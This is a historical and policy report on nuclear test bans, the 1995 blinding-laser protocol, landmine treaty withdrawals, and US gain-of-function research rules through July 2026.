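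Most of the laboratories' new machines were unfinished in 1999, so senators who opposed the treaty could also reasonably argue that nobody knew whether stewardship would work. Republican leaders also scheduled the vote at short notice. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty two years earlier, the test ban had no approaching deadline to put pressure on its opponents.

The United States still did not resume testing. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but the five older nuclear powers have announced no nuclear explosions since 1996. They have held back without a treaty in force, which suggests they have seen little to gain from new tests.

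In November 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. President Vladimir Putin said he was matching the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory and said it would test only if the United States did.

### The threat of new tests

On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that, because of other countries' testing programs, he had told the Pentagon to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, could not work out what he meant. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered missile and torpedo, but neither involved a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon tests missiles, while the Energy Department is responsible for explosive nuclear tests. Vice President JD Vance said that the arsenal worked, but that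 the country sometimes had to test it to make sure. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

Critics again appealed to American self-interest. The United States has carried out 1,030 nuclear tests and China only 45, so China's designers would probably learn more from resuming tests than America's would. Experts quoted in *Defense News* warned that a full American test would give rivals an excuse to catch up (Losey, 2025).

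On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its testing. He added that China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests.

The CTBTO, which runs the monitoring network, first said that it had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. On 17 February it added that its stations had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below 500 tons, the level at which the network can reliably identify a nuclear explosion, and the CTBTO could not determine their cause. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, places the events more than 100 kilometres from the Chinese test site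 at Lop Nur.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that the signal looked somewhat like an explosion's but said a natural earthquake could produce the same pattern. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing in the images that supported or disproved the charge. The United States may have secret intelligence that settles the matter, but it has not published any.

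Decoupling makes the seismic evidence hard to interpret. A 400-ton explosion in a rock cavity might look like one of 10 to 20 tons, and such a test could help China improve a small warhead. But an accuser could use the same reasoning to explain almost any faint tremor as a hidden bomb. An on-site inspection might help settle the question, but inspections remain impossible, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty.

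On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada. The NNSA (2026) said the experiment would help it detect decoupled explosions, and described the alleged Chinese test as an established fact. The experiment was not nuclear and did not break the moratorium.

In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), remarks delivered on 9 October, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball proposed that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary technical measures to show that nobody was secretly testing at their old sites. By early December the United States had not resumed nuclear explosions, and there were no confirmed reports that any other country had conducted one since Trump's order.

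## Blinding lasers and landmines since the 1995 Vienna conference

In the autumn of 1995, governments met in Vienna to tighten the rules on landmines, which were killing and maiming civilians in dozens of countries. They could not agree on mines but agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people. Armies had laid millions of mines, while no army was known to have fielded blinding lasers in significant numbers.

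A laser produces a narrow, intense beam of light, usually of a single wavelength. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a small point on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which can make a beam about 100,000 times as intense. A strong enough beam burns the retina or bursts its blood vessels before the victim can blink, and doctors cannot reverse the damage. Goggles that block one wavelength don't protect against a laser that switches between several.

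A laser weapon does damage with the beam itself, unlike a laser rangefinder or target designator. Developers usually said that such weapons were meant for enemy optical equipment. A beam aimed at a camera that feeds a screen harms only the camera, but binoculars gather more of the light and direct it into the user's eyes.

### Sweden and the Red Cross

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). It tried again with Switzerland in 1986, at an international Red Cross conference. Doswald-Beck, who was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few governments interested in the weapons objected and most of the others thought they were science fiction.

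The ICRC then noticed articles in military journals suggesting that the weapons were real. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings of experts, including laser specialists, eye doctors, psychiatrists and lawyers. At one meeting, experts compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding soldiers with lasers, but most favoured a new treaty.

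In 1988, US Army lawyers argued against a ban on blinding lasers. The laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, and many lawful weapons cause lasting wounds. The lawyers therefore saw no legal reason to forbid blinding, which left the victim alive, and thought it more humane than the alternatives.

Critics replied that this was the wrong comparison. Ann Peters, who attended the Vienna conference for Human Rights Watch, points out that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they wound. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but blinded soldiers never do. An army that replaced rifles with lasers would therefore blind many people who would otherwise have recovered. Armies also did not plan to replace their rifles, and a soldier who has just lost his sight is easier to kill. An attacker who cannot tell from a distance whether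 the laser has worked will probably shoot anyway.

The landmine problem gave the campaign its opportunity. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary bombs and a few other weapons. Most governments wanted to discuss only mines, but Sweden persuaded them to leave room for other proposals.

The ICRC had published its experts' findings as a book, but it needed something that busy officials and journalists would read. In September 1994 it issued an eight-page brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* The cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, linking a little-known weapon to one that people already thought disgraceful. Medical associations and veterans' groups joined the campaign, and 25 countries had spoken in favour of a ban by January 1995.

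### How the United States changed sides

At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, the United States was the only country to oppose any agreement on blinding lasers. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said the difficulties for legitimate military lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits". On 1 February, President Clinton told three members of Congress that negotiating on lasers would distract from landmines. Peters finds this argument unconvincing because all three members were leading supporters of a landmine ban.

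American forces covering the withdrawal of UN troops from Somalia early that year took experimental lasers with them. Arkin reports that their commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, forbade his troops to dazzle people with the lasers. Human Rights Watch cites a *New York Times* account in which senior Pentagon officials stopped the experiment at the last moment for "humane reasons". Both accounts may be true. The troops still used lasers to light up targets, and one crowd scattered when a spot of light appeared on a man's chest. Whoever gave the order, some people inside the American military had doubts about these weapons before most of the public criticism began.

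That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a laser weapon, the ZM-87, for sale at an arms fair in the Philippines. Norinco wrote in its sales leaflet that the weapon could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, and claimed that it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres. It weighed nearly 73 pounds with its tripod. The ICRC's experts had warned that blinding lasers would spread, and officials who had thought the danger remote could now see one advertised for sale.

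In May Human Rights Watch published its report on ten American laser programs. It focused mainly on the Laser Countermeasure System, or LCMS, which fitted onto an M-16 rifle. An Army legal review that the organisation obtained under the Freedom of Information Act showed that the LCMS could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away. Doswald-Beck credits the report, the press coverage and further contacts by the ICRC with prompting a high-level Pentagon study of the weapons. The Army still decided in June to buy a first batch. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Secretary of Defense William Perry, urging a policy against deliberately using lasers to blind.

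On 31 August the Army awarded the production contract. Human Rights Watch puts its value at $16.8 million, for 50 weapons and 25 low-power training units, while Arkin gives $12 million for 20 weapons. The Human Rights Watch figures are probably right, since the Spokesman-Review reported that the Army had planned to spend another $17 million on top of the $23 million already spent, and Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont also counted 75 units.

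The next day Perry reversed the department's position. He prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision", meaning the sight of people not using optical equipment, and supported negotiations to ban them. On 5 October his deputy ordered the Army to end the LCMS program, and the Pentagon announced this on 12 October. The Vienna conference adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons on 13 October.

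### Why the Pentagon gave way

Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon policy official, explained the reversal by saying that "many people were uncomfortable with" blinding and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Perry had found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of warfare. Smoke and dust also weakened the laser beams, and a soldier could not easily tell whether he had hit anyone. American forces had taken two types of laser weapon to the 1991 Gulf War but used neither.

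Low military utility explains why so few people fought for the weapons, but it does not explain the timing. Leahy told the Senate on 29 September that the Pentagon had conceded to him that it had no military need to destroy eyesight, yet had strongly opposed a ban (Congressional Record, 1995). The Pentagon therefore held the same view of the weapons' utility when it opposed a ban and when it later supported one. It also cited the weight of the LCMS, but earlier field tests had found the weapon too heavy, so weight does not explain why the Army signed a contract in August and lost the program five weeks later.

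Lodal's remark was about blinding, but the Army had described the LCMS as a weapon against optical equipment. It wanted about 2,500 of them, at $85,000 to $100,000 each. Part of the Army evidently saw some use for the weapon, although in the summer of 1995 it still had not worked out tactics for it.

Publicity was the biggest change between January and September. Members of Congress were now asking about once-obscure programs by name. The Chinese laser also mattered, because it showed that Americans could be victims. According to a Marine Corps document, enemy lasers could deny Marines "the ability to look directly toward the enemy". When announcing the cancellation, the Pentagon's spokesman spoke of a chance to stop the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon". Meselson had made much the same case against germ weapons in 1969.

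The Marine Corps document proposed to meet the threat of foreign lasers by buying a laser weapon for the Marines. The campaigners gave Perry the option of a ban instead, with a treaty text already drafted and a conference about to begin.

The campaign probably caused the Pentagon's reversal, in the sense that the department would otherwise have had no reason to settle its policy that summer. But its success depended on the department having to give up little. The LCMS was a small program, and Perry's wording protected rangefinders, bomb guidance and most of the other lasers the armed forces valued. The evidence is also limited, because Doswald-Beck and Peters both took part in the campaign and the Pentagon's explanations were public statements.

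The best sign that stigma mattered is that the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS. Human Rights Watch had complained in September that Perry's policy seemed written to let the LCMS survive, because the Army could say the weapon attacked optics. The Pentagon cancelled it anyway. Having just condemned blinding, the Pentagon would have struggled to defend a rifle attachment that could burn out a retina.

### What the protocol bans and allows

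The protocol has four short articles. The first prohibits using laser weapons designed to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, and prohibits transferring them to anyone else. The second requires governments to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid permanently blinding people with other lasers. The third exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use. The fourth defines permanent blindness as an incurable and seriously disabling loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200. This means being unable to see at 20 feet what most people can see at 200.

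| Activity | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Using or transferring a weapon designed to blind the naked eye permanently | Banned, even if the weapon has other functions |
| Developing, making or storing such a weapon | Not restricted |
| Accidentally blinding someone with a rangefinder | Allowed if the government took feasible precautions |
| Attacking a camera or electronic sensor | Allowed |
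| Attacking binoculars while someone is looking through them | Disputed |
| Dazzling someone with a laser designed for temporary effects | Allowed, with feasible precautions against permanent injury |

Much of the argument in Vienna was about the word "specifically". The American delegation wanted to ban weapons "specifically designed" to blind and said this included weapons with more than one function. The French understood the word to mean "exclusively", which would have let an army escape the ban by giving a blinding laser a second purpose. The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American interpretation into the text.

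An earlier draft would have prohibited blinding people with any laser "as a method of warfare". Britain and the United States objected that accidents could lead to war-crimes charges. Germany answered that governments should worry more about the victims. The delegates settled on a weaker duty to take precautions, which falls on governments rather than on individual soldiers.

Late in the negotiations, a small group of delegations added the exemption for lasers "used against optical equipment". Doswald-Beck argues that it cannot excuse an attack on someone holding binoculars, since the beam does nothing to the binoculars and directly blinds the person. Peters agrees, but calls the wording a significant exemption for weapons that in practice target the eye. An army using such a weapon could at least claim that it was aiming at the equipment.

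Ten governments wanted to ban production too. Four others objected that this would require inspections, which the conference had no time to negotiate. Inspections would have been difficult in any case, because the lasers in weapons and rangefinders can be almost identical. The protocol therefore has no means of verification.

In a memorandum of 1 November 1995, within three weeks of the conference, an Army lawyer claimed that governments had banned only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of an individual. Leahy and Representative Lane Evans complained to Perry, who rejected this reading in May 1996 and added that his department had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using". But in a letter to Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Don't hinder development of laser countermeasures*, a reader responding to a March 1997 article insisted that the 1988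 legal opinion remained the American position.

Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet used in battle, but she overlooks the 1899 ban on gas shells. Her claim also depends on what counts as use, since American military intelligence thought that lasers had probably injured soldiers' eyes in the Iran–Iraq war, and that troops might have aimed some of them deliberately. Campaigners against autonomous weapons later cited the protocol as a model.

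### Lasers since 1995

The protocol took effect in July 1998, and the United States joined in January 2009. More than 100 countries are now parties. There is no well-documented case of an army using a purpose-built blinding laser in battle since the Vienna conference. Doswald-Beck reported in 1996 that Norinco seemed to have withdrawn the ZM-87 from sale.

This record is good, but it is hard to tell how much the protocol contributed to it. The protocol has no inspectors, so nobody can rule out secret weapons. Armies may also have found that bullets, missiles and, later, drones served them better than blinding lasers. The ban probably discouraged open sales and purchases most, because a government could no longer advertise a weapon for its ability to blind.

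Dazzlers became more common. These lasers are supposed to overwhelm a person's sight briefly, for example to warn a driver approaching a checkpoint. Britain had put one on its warships in the early 1980s and later abandoned it. American troops in Iraq began using green dazzlers in 2006, and that August *The Army Lawyer* published "Lasers are Lawful Non-Lethal Weapons" by Richard Jackson and Jason Hutchinson.

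The safety of laser dazzlers depends on distance. A beam that merely dazzles someone several hundred metres away may burn the retina of someone much closer, and soldiers in combat cannot always judge the range. Two specialists whom Human Rights Watch quoted in 1995 thought it almost impossible to dazzle someone in daylight without causing permanent damage. Dazzlers built to limit the dose can reduce this danger, but the protocol sets no technical standard for them.

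Governments have often accused one another of pointing lasers at crews. In 2018 the United States said lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured two American pilots, which China denied. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding the crew of one of its vessels, according to Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023). China said it had not aimed at the crew. In July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of targeting one of its aircraft with a laser, and that November Britain said a Russian ship had pointed lasers at its pilots.

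None of these incidents clearly broke the protocol. They happened outside open war between the countries involved, and nobody showed that the lasers were built to blind permanently. The incidents show that crews can harass one another with lasers while staying within the wording of the ban.

Most laser incidents are not military. American pilots reported 4,470 laser strikes on aircraft in 2026 up to mid-September, although the number was falling for the third year in a row (Washenko, 2026, *FAA says laser strikes on aircraft fell for the third consecutive year*). Militaries also continue to work legally on lasers that destroy equipment. In August 2026, American forces in Texas used one to shoot down three drones belonging to Mexican drug cartels (Stone, 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*).

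### Landmines after the deadlock

Landmines were a harder problem because armies already relied on them. The Vienna conference worked by consensus, so a few governments could block a ban. When delegates met again in 1996, they restricted how armies could use mines, but many governments and campaigners thought the new rules were too weak. Canada then invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one separately.

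In December 1997, 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. It bans the use, production, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on them or touching a wire. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines. The treaty went much further than the laser protocol, which did not prohibit production, and its members have since destroyed more than 50 million stored mines.

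Negotiating separately produced a stronger treaty, but China, Russia and the United States never joined. Clinton had supported a ban early on, but his government decided that it still needed mines to defend South Korea. The stigma still had some effect on the United States. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that for decades the country produced no new anti-personnel mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also spent more than any other country on clearing mines.

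Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed how its neighbours judged anti-personnel mines. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia had joined the mine ban treaty between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012 (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*). In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving because security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" (Ukrinform, *Poland, Baltic States pulling from anti-personnel landmines convention*). Finland came to the same conclusion. Mines can slow an invasion and force attackers onto routes that the defenders can cover with artillery, which matters to a small army with a long border.

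Opponents replied that soldiers and children alike can set off mines, which remain dangerous for decades. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) records that in June 2025 a Cambodian mine survivor, Tun Channereth, delivered an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates to the treaty's president. The three Baltic states still left in December 2025. Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty* (2026) reported Finland's departure on 10 January, and Poland followed in February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines.

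The treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is at war, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The other members declared that the treaty does not allow this, but they had no practical way to make Ukraine comply. The United States had already agreed in 2024 to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines. In December 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits on American use of these mines.

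All five governments that left the treaty cited the danger from Russia, which is strong evidence that military utility can overcome stigma when a government fears invasion. But utility does not explain everything, since Norway also borders Russia and said in 2025 that it would stay. The treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals, and most have remained.

Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) partly blames new use, production and acquisition of mines for the rise. European withdrawals from the mine ban treaty can hardly have contributed, since the first took effect in the last days of the year. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, and Syria.

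Governments have had much less reason to leave the laser protocol. When they accepted it, none had to destroy a large stock of weapons or rewrite its plans for defending a border, and they kept the right to use most of the lasers their armies wanted.

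## Gain-of-function research, 2011 to 2026

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as altering bacteria to produce insulin. The dispute concerns a small number of experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. The scientists who run them usually want to prevent pandemics, and the Biological Weapons Convention allows research for that purpose. Critics therefore could not attack the work as a weapons program, as they had with blinding lasers and mines. They argued instead that a laboratory accident or misuse of a published method could cause the kind of pandemic the scientists were trying to prevent.

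### The bird-flu experiments

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the bird-flu virus H5N1 so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets because flu affects them much as it affects people. By then doctors had confirmed nearly 600 human cases of H5N1, and about 60 percent of those patients had died. Most had caught the virus from poultry, and it rarely passed between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both projects.

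Virologists defended the work mainly as early warning. Some experts had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread through the air between mammals, and the experiments gave governments a reason to keep preparing vaccines against it. Laboratories also learned from the results which genetic changes to look for in samples from birds and patients. If a worrying combination appeared on a farm, officials could kill the flock and start work on a vaccine before the virus adapted to people.

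The virus that causes MERS, a severe lung disease first identified in 2012, does not make ordinary mice ill, so coronavirus researchers wanted to adapt it to mice to test drugs and vaccines. At a 2014 symposium summarised in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the epidemiologist Christophe Fraser warned against rules that would hinder this kind of work, but acknowledged wide concern about a very small number of experiments that made pathogens both highly transmissible and highly harmful.

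Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, became the best-known critic. He doubted that the ferret experiments would help much with surveillance, because few countries test enough animals to catch a dangerous strain in time, the virus could become transmissible through changes nobody had studied, and the same change can have different effects in different strains. He and Alison Galvani argued in 2014 that safer methods, such as studying single proteins or viruses that cannot reproduce, could answer many of the same questions. On this view, supporters had to show how much the risky experiments would add to what safer research could provide. Alta Charo, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, noticed at the symposium that speakers kept switching between this added benefit and the total benefit, often without saying so.

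### How many deaths to expect

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, estimated the expected deaths from one laboratory working for one year on a flu virus that could spread between people. Expected deaths are the number of people an accident would kill, multiplied by the probability of the accident. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people comes to 1,000 expected deaths, although most likely nobody would die.

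They began with the rate at which workers infect themselves. American high-containment laboratories had reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or roughly 0.2 percent a year for each laboratory. Modelling studies suggested that one infected worker would have a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting an outbreak that nobody could contain. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year:

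0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012, or about 1 in 1,000

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a flu pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The higher figure assumes that the virus infects a third of the world and kills 60 percent of those infected, the death rate among confirmed H5N1 patients. They multiplied these figures by the 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic to get 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The 1-in-10,000 chance would give 200 to 140,000.

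Fouchier and other virologists objected to every input.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby's value | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infected worker, per laboratory-year | 0.2 percent | The recorded infections did not involve viruses, and Fouchier's laboratory took extra precautions |
| Chance that one infection starts a pandemic | 5 to 60 percent | Staff had vaccines and antiviral drugs, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people |
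| Deaths in a pandemic | 2 million to 1.4 billion | Doctors miss mild cases, so H5N1 probably kills fewer than 60 percent of the people it infects |

Fouchier calculated in 2015, using his own inputs, that his laboratory might start a pandemic about once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. At that rate, even a virus that killed 1.4 billion people would add about 0.04 expected deaths a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby rejected the figure as implausible. Multiplying the effects of several precautions is valid only if the precautions fail independently, and a worker who ignores one rule may well ignore others.

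The two sides' estimates of the chance of a pandemic differed by a factor of at least three million, and experience could not settle which was closer to the truth. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, workers caught the SARS virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. In Beijing it spread to other people and killed one of them before officials contained it. Critics could point out that viruses escape even from good laboratories, while defenders could answer that none of these escapes had started a pandemic. Fouchier still seems much too confident in his figure, because nobody has enough experience of any laboratory to justify a claim about billions of years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range reflected the uncertainty better, but it was so wide that it could support either a ban or tighter precautions.

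The calculation also left out the research's possible benefits. If the research made a natural pandemic even slightly less deadly, it might save more lives than it endangered, but nobody had good data to estimate this benefit either.

### The biosecurity board reverses itself

At first American officials worried more about terrorists than accidents. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, reviewed both ferret papers in late 2011. In December it recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not enforce this advice. The journals held the papers while officials looked for a legal way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. The officials never found a practical one. In February 2012 a World Health Organization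 meeting, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full.

On 30 March the board changed its position, supporting Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier's revision made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Members had also received a secret intelligence briefing, and on 29 March the government had issued new rules for reviewing such research. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that officials had picked speakers who would favour publication. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

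New information gave the board a respectable reason to change its position, but the board also had no workable alternative. The experiments were finished, many scientists already knew the main results, and the only remaining choice was whether to publish the details.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues declared a 60-day moratorium on making H5N1 more transmissible, so that they could explain the work's benefits and governments could review their policies. They extended the moratorium and ended it on 23 January 2013. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that a month later the American government released two documents on research with dangerous pathogens. To get federal money for this kind of H5N1 experiment, scientists now had to show, among other things, that no safer method could answer the same question. The moratorium gave officials time to write these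 rules, but the people who wanted to do the experiments decided when it started and ended.

### The accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta handled anthrax samples they wrongly believed were dead, possibly exposing dozens of people. On 1 July a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom on NIH's campus. Ten days later the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. Nobody fell ill, and none of these incidents involved gain-of-function research.

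On 14 July Lipsitch and other scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for limits on experiments that might create pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks and benefits properly. Hundreds of scientists signed their statement. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that laboratories could do the work safely under existing rules.

On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It asked scientists with existing grants to pause such work voluntarily. NIH identified 21 affected projects. It later exempted five on flu and five on MERS, while the other eleven stayed on hold.

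The White House cited the accidents when it announced the pause, and the timing supports that explanation, because the argument about accidents had been public for more than two years without stopping the funding. The accidents gave officials a reason to act quickly, but they had happened during other kinds of work, so they alone do not explain why officials paused this research in particular. Officials got that reason from the critics, who had already argued that an ordinary mistake would matter much more in a laboratory that held a pandemic virus, and who repeated the argument within days of the last disclosure.

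The pause also shifted the burden of proof. Harvey Fineberg, who opened the 2014 symposium, observed that in 2011 the biosecurity board had to justify any limit on publication. After the pause, scientists had to show that their experiments were safe and useful enough to continue. Charo said this mattered because many experiments fall into a "grey zone", where experts disagree about whether the benefits exceed the risks. Those experiments stop if scientists must prove they are worthwhile, but go ahead if the government must prove they are too dangerous.

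### The risk study and the 2017 rules

To inform a permanent policy, NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, about $1 million to study the risks and benefits. Gryphon's report, finished in 2016, ran to more than 1,000 pages. The firm mostly compared altered strains with natural ones and avoided estimating the absolute chance of a pandemic, because laboratories kept poor records of human error. It found that only a few kinds of experiment would create a strain much riskier than the strains laboratories already handled. The biosecurity board then recommended extra review for those few kinds and no new restrictions on the rest.

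NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, and the eleven remaining projects could again seek funding. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, would then review any proposal that NIH expected to produce a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. The reviewers had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method existed. In 2018 they approved work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier, but the public learned of this only when *Science* reported it in February 2019. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that the department had disclosed neither the reviewers' names nor their reasoning.

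By early 2022 the department had reviewed only three projects. The process was secret, so outsiders could not tell whether very few proposals posed this kind of danger, as Gryphon's findings suggested, or NIH staff were interpreting the rules narrowly when they decided which ones to send. The main result of the three-year pause was a review that affected very few experiments.

### What COVID-19 changed

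COVID-19 first appeared in Wuhan, China, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology is a leading laboratory for bat coronaviruses. NIH had sent the institute about $600,000 through EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, and some of the research it funded involved altered bat viruses. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes these viruses as only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that one altered virus made mice sicker than expected. NIH had not sent the project for the special review it introduced in 2017.

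The pandemic's origin is still disputed. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory leak was more likely than a natural origin. That June an expert group at the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence pointed to a natural jump from animals, but said it could not rule out a leak because China had not shared enough information.

Whatever its origin, COVID-19 affected the debate by making the risk of a pandemic seem real. It killed more than seven million people by official counts, well above the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. It also led millions of people who had never heard of gain-of-function research to wonder whether such research had killed their relatives.

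The subject also became partisan. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, accused Anthony Fauci, the head of NIH's infectious disease institute, of lying when he denied that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Fauci replied that the work did not meet the official definition. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'* calls this dispute over the definition a flashpoint of the pandemic. Both men could be partly right, because the everyday meaning of the term covers far more experiments than the government's category for review. But people who already distrusted NIH thought the distinction sounded like an evasion.

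Trust in scientists fell too. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in October 2023, and it fell much further among Republicans. In 2023 Florida's Republican-led legislature banned all research in the state that was likely to create more dangerous pandemic pathogens. The old arrangement had depended on people trusting NIH to choose which of its own projects needed further review, and fewer politicians were now willing to defend it.

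### A new policy and a sudden halt

The Biden administration released stricter rules in May 2024, prompted, according to *Science*, by the pandemic and concern about the Wuhan grants. The rules required special review for more experiments, but were narrower than a 2023 proposal that had worried many researchers. Lipsitch gave the policy "a grade of A minus", Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would still tell the public little about the research it reviewed. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who had warned against impeding useful virus research, was also largely positive. The rules had brought the two sides closer than at any time since 2011.

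The policy was due to begin on 6 May 2025 but never took full effect. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but several other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop useful, fairly safe studies.

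In June NIH announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend other such research. The following month *Nature* reported that NIH had suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis, which had played little part in the earlier dispute. The suspensions lasted much longer than the order had implied because the White House missed its own deadline by nearly eleven months.

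### The July 2026 policy

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya announced it on 28 July as the first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)).

An experiment has to meet two conditions to fall under the ban. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

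- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or avoid detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy sets no numerical threshold for this. One of its examples is a surge in hospital admissions that prevents the health system from working properly.

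| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |
| Research that could potentially become dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if an independent board finds that it does not meet the definition |
| Research involving countries or organisations "of concern" | Banned |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and the institution's safeguards |

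Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into these categories, and the independent board may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists say do not. A scientist whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Officials can request a faster review, within 30 days, for research that responds to an emergency or is critical to national security.

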